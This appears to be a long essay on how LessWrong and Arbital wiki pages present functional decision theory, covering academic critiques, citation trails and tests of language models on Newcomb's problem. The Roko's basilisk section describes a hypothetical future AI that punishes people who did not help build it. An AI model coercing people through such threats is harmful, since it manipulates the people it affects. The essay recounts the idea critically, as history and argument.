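LessWrong's *Functional Decision Theory* page has two paragraphs of text. The first defines FDT and claims that it "outperforms" CDT and EDT, with Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Parfit's hitchhiker as examples. The second works through Newcomb's problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced a companion paper on FDT, had already made the stronger claim that FDT outperforms "all earlier theories" in every case considered.

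This is true if you count everyone who meets the driver in the desert, since agents who would pay do far better. But among agents who have already reached the city, those who refuse to pay are $1,000 richer. The wiki relies on the first comparison when it uses the word "outperforms", but gives no argument for it. The paper defends that comparison by arguing that if you would be glad to hear that your daughter followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want, it would be strange for some other theory to be correct.

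Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For example, someone might punish any agent that chooses as a copy of an FDT agent would. An FDT agent would always be punished, even though the punishment depends only on behavior. They consider this problem unfair but have no general test that rules it out. The wiki leaves out the restriction to fair problems.

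Edits to the page have softened other words. An early one, recorded in LessWrong's revision history, changed "developed" by Yudkowsky and Soares to "described" by them. This fits the paper, which lists Dai, Drescher and several philosophers as having had similar ideas. Between late March and 23 November 2026, edits to LessWrong's text also added the phrase "an attempt at a logical decision theory" and changed "does better than CDT" to "ends with better outcomes than CDT", but left "outperforms" in place.

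### Why Dai isn't an author

According to paragraphs Demski added to LessWrong's TDT page in 2025, the paper's authors wanted an umbrella term for theories like TDT and UDT, and they invited Dai to join them. He declined because the paper came to rely heavily on ideas from CDT, whereas he meant UDT to be closer to EDT.

Soares remembers it similarly. Rob Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, quotes him as recalling that Dai didn't endorse the paper's focus on causal diagrams, and that this was "a reason" Dai declined. Dai has said he finds conditioning simpler and more elegant. He had originally specified UDT that way, and he thought people would wonder what had changed his mind if his name appeared on a causal-style paper.

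The page is less reliable about what the umbrella term was meant to cover. In the 2021 exchange, Demski says FDT may or may not be updateless, and that the version that updates is basically TDT. Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, answers that the term wasn't meant to include TDT. The TDT page gives only Demski's view and calls the paper "agnostic" about updating.

The paper treats FDT as updateless. Its formula doesn't condition on x, and the authors say that Fiona, their model FDT agent, doesn't react to observations by conditioning her probabilities. An agent using the formula would therefore pay in counterfactual mugging, as a UDT agent would. Bensinger confirms that the authors meant FDT to be updateless. They meant to leave open whether an agent should use counterfactuals, as in CDT, or conditional probabilities, as in EDT.

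The wiki's pages also conflict on whether FDT chooses whole policies. The older UDT page said that FDT lacked the repair Dai made in UDT 1.1, while an Arbital page includes policies in FDT's formula. Each is right about a different version of FDT. The formula printed in the paper chooses one output at a time, like UDT 1.0. In two footnotes, the authors say they prefer a version that chooses policies, but left it out because it matters only in some problems with several agents.

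*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (June 2025), one of the posts listed on the LessWrong page, describes such a problem. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy, but one learns that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate. The guard's payoffs are slightly higher. Under the printed formula, the guard chooses the output for "guard" and the inmate chooses the output for "inmate". Neither output affects the other, so both defect. An agent that knew about the game in advance would rather commit to cooperating in either role. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that FDT was, as far as they knew, "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that its followers wouldn't want to switch to another theory. The game is a counterexample to that claim for the printed formula, but not for the version in the footnotes.

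### Schwarz's referee report

The text of the FDT page mentions no critics, although *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, claims that only a handful of academic decision theorists accept the theory. The list of posts below the text is far more balanced. In March 2026, its highest-scoring entry was a critique by the philosopher William MacAskill, and it also included a reply to another philosopher, Wolfgang Schwarz.

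Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended accepting it after major revisions, but it had already gone through one round and the editors rejected it. He published his objections in 2018. *On Functional Decision Theory* begins with someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who expects someone to refuse will leave them alone.

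FDT's advice depends on how likely the blackmailer is to misjudge someone, which Schwarz doesn't specify. Someone disposed to pay loses $1, while someone disposed to refuse loses everything, but only if the blackmailer misjudges them. If ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when the chance of that mistake is below one in a million. (Yudkowsky and Soares make an error in a similar calculation. With a demand for $1,000, they have Fiona pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but she should pay only above 0.1%.) If the blackmailer is reliable enough, the disagreement is real, and Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

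Schwarz also disputes how the theories are scored. People already facing a blackmailer do better by following CDT, while FDT agents face one less often. He thinks it more appropriate to ask which theory gives better results across many problems, however they arose, though he concedes that he can't prove this either.

In another of Schwarz's cases, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. Your father probably followed FDT when he faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't be here, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents lead much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. Defenders of FDT can reply that he compares only people who were born, so the dispute is again about whom to count.

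Schwarz explains FDT's successes against blackmailers differently. A CDT agent that is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in isn't worth blackmailing, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate. So you can get these benefits by changing what an agent wants, without a new theory of rational choice. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where his CDT agent still takes both boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

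His most serious objection is to the undefined step. Mathematicians make impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but anything follows from those. If FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also hold a million dollars. The agent also cannot keep its ordinary beliefs about arithmetic, because they imply that the supposition is false. This undermines the paper's claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from simpler principles of preference, also covers FDT. According to Schwarz, the theorem requires the revised beliefs to be coherent, and it requires an agent who supposes an act to become certain of performing it. In the blackmail case, however, supposing that FDT outputs "refuse" makes it likely that no threat arrives and the agent never refuses.

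In a comment on MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski answers that every theory eventually faces this problem. He argues that if physics is mathematics, then supposing you had acted differently also means supposing a mathematical falsehood. He cites logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but admits that so far it yields something closer to EDT than to FDT. Another commenter rejects the premise, arguing that you can suppose a physical system's state suddenly changed, and ask what it would do next, without altering any mathematics. Demski says the problem is serious enough to be damning if some other approach could avoid it.

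Levinstein and Soares defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal. The 2017 version, by Soares and Levinstein, had opened by claiming that CDT and EDT face "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract drops the word "fatal". The new wording is fairer to the rival theories because, as Schwarz had pointed out, their defenders don't accept that the usual cases refute them.

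The case in the title, Death in Damascus, is the basis for one of the best arguments against CDT. Suppose that for $1 you can buy a truly random coin that gives you a 50% chance of escape. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a CDT agent refuses to buy it. The agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it acts as if it already had at least a 50% chance of escape without the coin. This argument doesn't rely on comparing different people's winnings. However, it doesn't provide a way to build FDT's diagram, and the 2020 abstract still bases the theory on subjunctive dependence.

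### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the highest payoff if you know what state the world is in and what each act will bring you. His example has two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you choose it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that you would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It wrote in a note to you that it had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

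FDT recommends Left because, if your decision function output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and there would be no bomb. But you can see that there is a bomb, so FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

Demski rejects the principle. He judges a choice by the odds at the time the problem was set up. By those odds, a policy of taking Left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. On his view, complaining about the bomb is like losing a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds and then calling the bet irrational. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler can't withdraw the stake after losing, whereas MacAskill's agent can still avoid the bomb by paying $100.

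Dai instead questions whether you know your situation. If the simulation saw no bomb, the prediction was about what you would do in that case, so UDT lets you take Right when you see one. If the simulation saw a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. You might still take Right out of selfishness, since a simulated person gains nothing by saving the real one. UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness, but Dai concedes that humans plausibly have it, and he thinks a version of MacAskill's argument works for them.

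MacAskill's next objection applies to the FDT page's claim that Omega "must have used some kind of model" of the agent's decision procedure to predict it accurately. That doesn't follow, because if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor can beat chance by asking where you come from. FDT would then seem to recommend two-boxing, as TDT does when the predictor is a psychologist who relies on age and profession. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing for weak predictors. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

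MacAskill adds that FDT's advice must flip at some arbitrary point as a crude mechanism gradually becomes more like a predictor. Uncertainty can smooth out the change. With a perfect predictor, an FDT agent should one-box if it gives even a 0.1% probability that the prediction depends on its function. But this assumes there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on the function, and MacAskill denies that there is. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It may be computing the negative of each answer, or the same answers in a different notation. On his view, only our interpretation decides which. Demski agrees that this is a big challenge, but he thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which organisms are suffering.

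Finally, MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse the question of which act is right with the question of which way of deciding is best to have. Under CDT, it can be right to become someone who keeps promises to drivers, even though paying the driver once you are safe is a mistake. Demski replies that this separation is the trouble with CDT, since it recommends adopting a different theory for many future problems. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) agrees with MacAskill that the dispute is between two different projects.

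### An attempt to fill the gap

Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) is the most detailed recent work on the undefined step. Hebbar points out that Pearl's operator was made for causal effects, which lie in the future, so the agent can't have observed them yet. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent has already observed that it is in the city, and this depends on what its function outputs. The agent wouldn't pay if it kept this observation, so Hebbar's operator makes it forget every observation downstream of its decision, then cuts the links leading into the decision and sets its value.

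To draw the diagram, Hebbar proposes inferring the direction of logical dependence from patterns of probability, as statisticians do with causes. These patterns disappear once the agent knows the facts involved, so it would have to return to a state in which it didn't know them. Alternatively, it could treat two facts as related if their shortest proofs share structure. A commenter objects that this would detect only facts that support each other, because a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove. Hebbar's procedure still starts with an intuitive guess at the diagram, which he says a proper formalization would eliminate.

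## How the ideas reached readers outside LessWrong

Nobody appears to have published traffic or citation figures for the wiki's decision-theory pages. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, a history centered on TDT, UDT and their relatives, includes figures such as the 1.13 million Google Scholar mentions of "decision theory" for 2012. But that figure covers the whole field, so it doesn't show how many people read the wiki's pages.

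That leaves links, citations and copied wording. Wording that matches the wiki may have come from the wiki's sources instead. The wiki's statement of counterfactual mugging is very close to Nesov's original post, and its definition of FDT follows the abstract of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

### Introductions for different readers

LessWrong's entry page for logical decision theories defines them in one sentence, as ways of choosing as if you determine the output of your own decision algorithm. It also offers longer introductions in tabs and links to the paper on functional decision theory for people who prefer papers. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* describes four introductions, one each for economists, computer scientists, analytic philosophers and "everyone else".

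The versions for economists and computer scientists start from problems their readers already have. The economists' version covers voting, bargaining and the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who looks only at the consequences of accepting will take $1 out of $10, and a proposer who foresees this will offer $1. A proposer who expects low offers to be refused will offer more. The computer scientists' version explains how two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither audience has to care about Omega first, which makes this approach better than that of the wiki's shorter pages.

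Much of this outreach remains unfinished. Arbital also had a landing page that began an interactive guide by asking readers about their background and mathematical level. The imported copy carries a note that the guide "didn't lead anywhere" and a recommendation that readers choose an introduction themselves. The philosophers' introduction is still marked as a draft. On Arbital's old entry page, a reader complains that the link to the formal paper leads to nothing.

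LessWrong's page on functional decision theory gives a newcomer less help. Most of it is a list of tagged posts. In March 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares's paper was first on the list and a post about crowdfunding was second. A discussion of whether non-experts should have strong opinions about Gaza was also near the top, while *An Intuitive Introduction to Functional Decision Theory* was close to the bottom.

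### Who copied and who cited

The best evidence that somebody used the wiki itself is a grammatical slip repeated on AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI safety. Both the site and the wiki's FDT page contain the wording "agents should treat one's decision" as the output of a function. The paper's abstract also uses "one's decision", but in a sentence where it is grammatical. AISafety.info's text on decision theory also links to seven LessWrong wiki pages and to Arbital's entry page.

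AISafety.info also uses the FDT page's three examples. The wiki specifies which rival theory FDT beats in each case, but the site says only that logical decision theories can outperform "other forms of decision theory" in all three. A reader could easily conclude that CDT gets the smoking lesion wrong, when it gives the same advice as FDT.

Within LessWrong, the pages have served as a common starting point for discussion. A 2019 post asking why anyone should pay in counterfactual mugging quotes the wiki's statement of the problem in full. Demski replied at length, and the questioner later said that the symmetric version, which the wiki's page now describes, had made the puzzle clearer. This is good evidence that people working on the problem used the page, but those people were already LessWrong users.

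Academic use is harder to find, but Armstrong's Oxford report *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) cites the old wiki's page on UDT. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether someone is woken once or twice, and she must judge the probability of heads without remembering any earlier awakening.

Armstrong sets the probability aside and asks what Sleeping Beauty should do. The answer depends on how much she cares about her other awakenings. Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, and that she knows she will decide the same way every time. If she wants the largest total, she should pay up to about 67 cents, because she would buy two winning tickets on tails and one losing ticket on heads. If she wants the highest average per awakening, she should pay at most 50 cents.

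Armstrong calls his theory the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning from the fact that you exist. In one footnote he cites the wiki page on UDT for outsiders who need a definition, and in others he cites LessWrong posts. He is unlikely to have learned about UDT from the wiki page himself, since he had been posting on LessWrong since at least February 2010.

Other papers cite the original sources. MIRI's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites a LessWrong post on the "agent simulates predictor" problem, along with Yudkowsky's paper on TDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026), a paper on Newcomb's problem, cites the FDT paper. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits counterfactual mugging to Nesov and restates it as a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card, may show it, and wants others to think it is low. If she always shows a low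 card, then hiding her card reveals that it is high. To keep a high card secret, she has to hide low ones too, which leaves her worse off whenever she draws one.

Researchers ought to cite whoever had the idea, so citations of the wiki probably undercount the researchers who consulted it. Rice's timeline cites the wiki's page on counterfactual mugging, but only alongside Nesov's post.

In *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), a programmer describes finding counterfactual mugging on Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In Alexander's version, God asks for $5 if a coin lands heads, and would have given $1,000,000 after tails to anyone he predicted would pay. A policy of paying is therefore worth about $500,000 on average, roughly a hundred times as much as in Nesov's version.

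Alexander then imagines a poor man telling a rich man that, if their positions were reversed, he would have given to charity if he had predicted that the rich man would do the same. This comes close to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing fair rules without knowing your own place in society. Alexander admits that the poor man may not be able to predict what anyone would do, and without that ability the argument loses its link to the mugging. The programmer liked the part about charity but disliked the "rationalist" talk of basilisks and superintelligence at the start and end of Alexander's post. His own post doesn't mention Nesov or the wiki.

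### The basilisk and Wikipedia

Roko's basilisk brought TDT far more publicity than any reference page. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped build it. He started from the claim that two agents who know they both follow TDT can cooperate without communicating. If people could also foresee the later agent making a threat, he argued, it could influence them before it existed. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

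One of Yudkowsky's two replies was that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone once it existed. That can't satisfy someone who accepts TDT, because a traveler who has reached the city also gains nothing by paying the driver. His other, much stronger reply was that the threat works only if people have a kind of knowledge of the future AI's reasoning that they lack. Omega's prediction depends on the player's choice only because Omega can model the player, and nobody in 2010 could model a superintelligence.

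In November 2026, Wikipedia's article on the basilisk cited LessWrong's wiki page about it twelve times, but for TDT it cited Yudkowsky's paper instead. Wikipedia's article on Newcomb's problem cited the FDT paper and Drescher's book but none of LessWrong's pages. The problem already had an audience before LessWrong existed, since Martin Gardner had written about it in *Scientific American* in 1974.

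An editor nominated Wikipedia's article on Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT for deletion, citing "No evidence of notability" (*Articles for deletion/Functional Decision Theory*, 2025), and an administrator deleted it on 28 January 2025. By June somebody had written a new draft, conceding that FDT "hasn't gained much traction in academic philosophy" but describing it as widely adopted among rationalists, effective altruists and people working on AI safety.

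For that second claim, the draft cites a *Wired* article and the 21 March 2025 version of the wiki's FDT page. The text of that version has no information on how many people accept FDT. The posts listed below it show that people on LessWrong discuss the theory, but several are attacks on it. At least half of the draft's twelve references predate FDT, so they can't show that anyone outside FDT's own circle has noticed it.

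### What language models answer

Language models learn from text collected across the web, which very likely includes LessWrong. In June 2025 a LessWrong user called jackmastermind gave nine models Newcomb's problem with web search turned off. According to *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, all nine chose one box, though Mistral's model had to be pressed for an answer. In March 2026 Olivia Scharfman tested seven newer models for *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, and all seven also chose one box.

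| Test | Models | Question | One-boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | o4-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3, Mistral Small v3.1, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" | 9 of 9 |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max | "Personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, with a confidence for each | 7 of 7 |

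Models that simply repeated academic decision theorists would mostly take both boxes, but the models in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* favored one. So did 63% of respondents to LessWrong's 2013 survey, while 7% favored two. One commenter noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", a name that wasn't in the prompt and that the commenter thought few philosophers would use. Jackmastermind agreed that this pointed to LessWrong, but found it odd that no model had mentioned TDT, UDT or FDT. When another commenter repeated the test, o4-mini mentioned UDT and Gemini mentioned TDT.

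The vocabulary is decent evidence that the models were trained on text from LessWrong or something influenced by it, but weaker evidence about why they take one box. Scharfman lists five possible explanations, including training data, the preferences of the people who rate models' answers, and the possibility that one-boxing is correct, but doesn't test them against each other.

Scharfman also asked whether the models would change their answer if the million became $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Scharfman takes switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle, but DeepSeek's arithmetic was correct. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 = $1,010.01. EDT recommends two boxes unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok calculated the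 same two values and still took one box, which Scharfman calls more principled but which is a mistake under EDT.

In the smoking lesion problem, every model that answered chose to smoke (Qwen declined). FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, but an EDT agent that uses the tickle defense can give the same answers.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have built a much larger test. Their dataset has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory implies, and the other 130 ask for the model's own view. Random guessing would score 40% on the first group. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 98%. According to Scharfman's summary, the team's 2024 paper found that models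 that did better on the first group, and on general benchmarks, were also more likely to one-box. Better reasoning might lead to one-boxing, but more capable models have usually also been trained on more text, so they could be imitating it.

The most suggestive result is in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), which reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. A model could arrive at one-boxing by itself, but it must have learned the name "functional decision theory" somewhere. The academic literature offers little support for the theory, so LessWrong and MIRI's papers are the obvious sources.

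The main experiment shows that later training can instead push a model toward CDT. The researchers had Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, in groups of 16 attempts, and scored each attempt by its average result against the others. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, and mutual defection earned nothing. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average about −0.07 and the defectors about 1.07, so training reinforces defection even though a group that all cooperates does better than one that all defects. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On Oesterheld's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way.

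In one of those questions, the model reads that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing on LessWrong, and has to say whether it agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT, which recommends two-boxing, about 12% of the time before the training and 25% after it. Some of the CDT answers, even before the training, dismissed LessWrong as a "hive mind". Kimi has evidently learned both LessWrong's views and what critics say about the forum.

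None of these tests traces an answer to particular training text. That would require training two otherwise identical models, one with LessWrong's text and one without, and comparing their answers. Separating the effect of the wiki's few pages from that of the posts and papers they summarize would require a third model, trained on everything except those pages.
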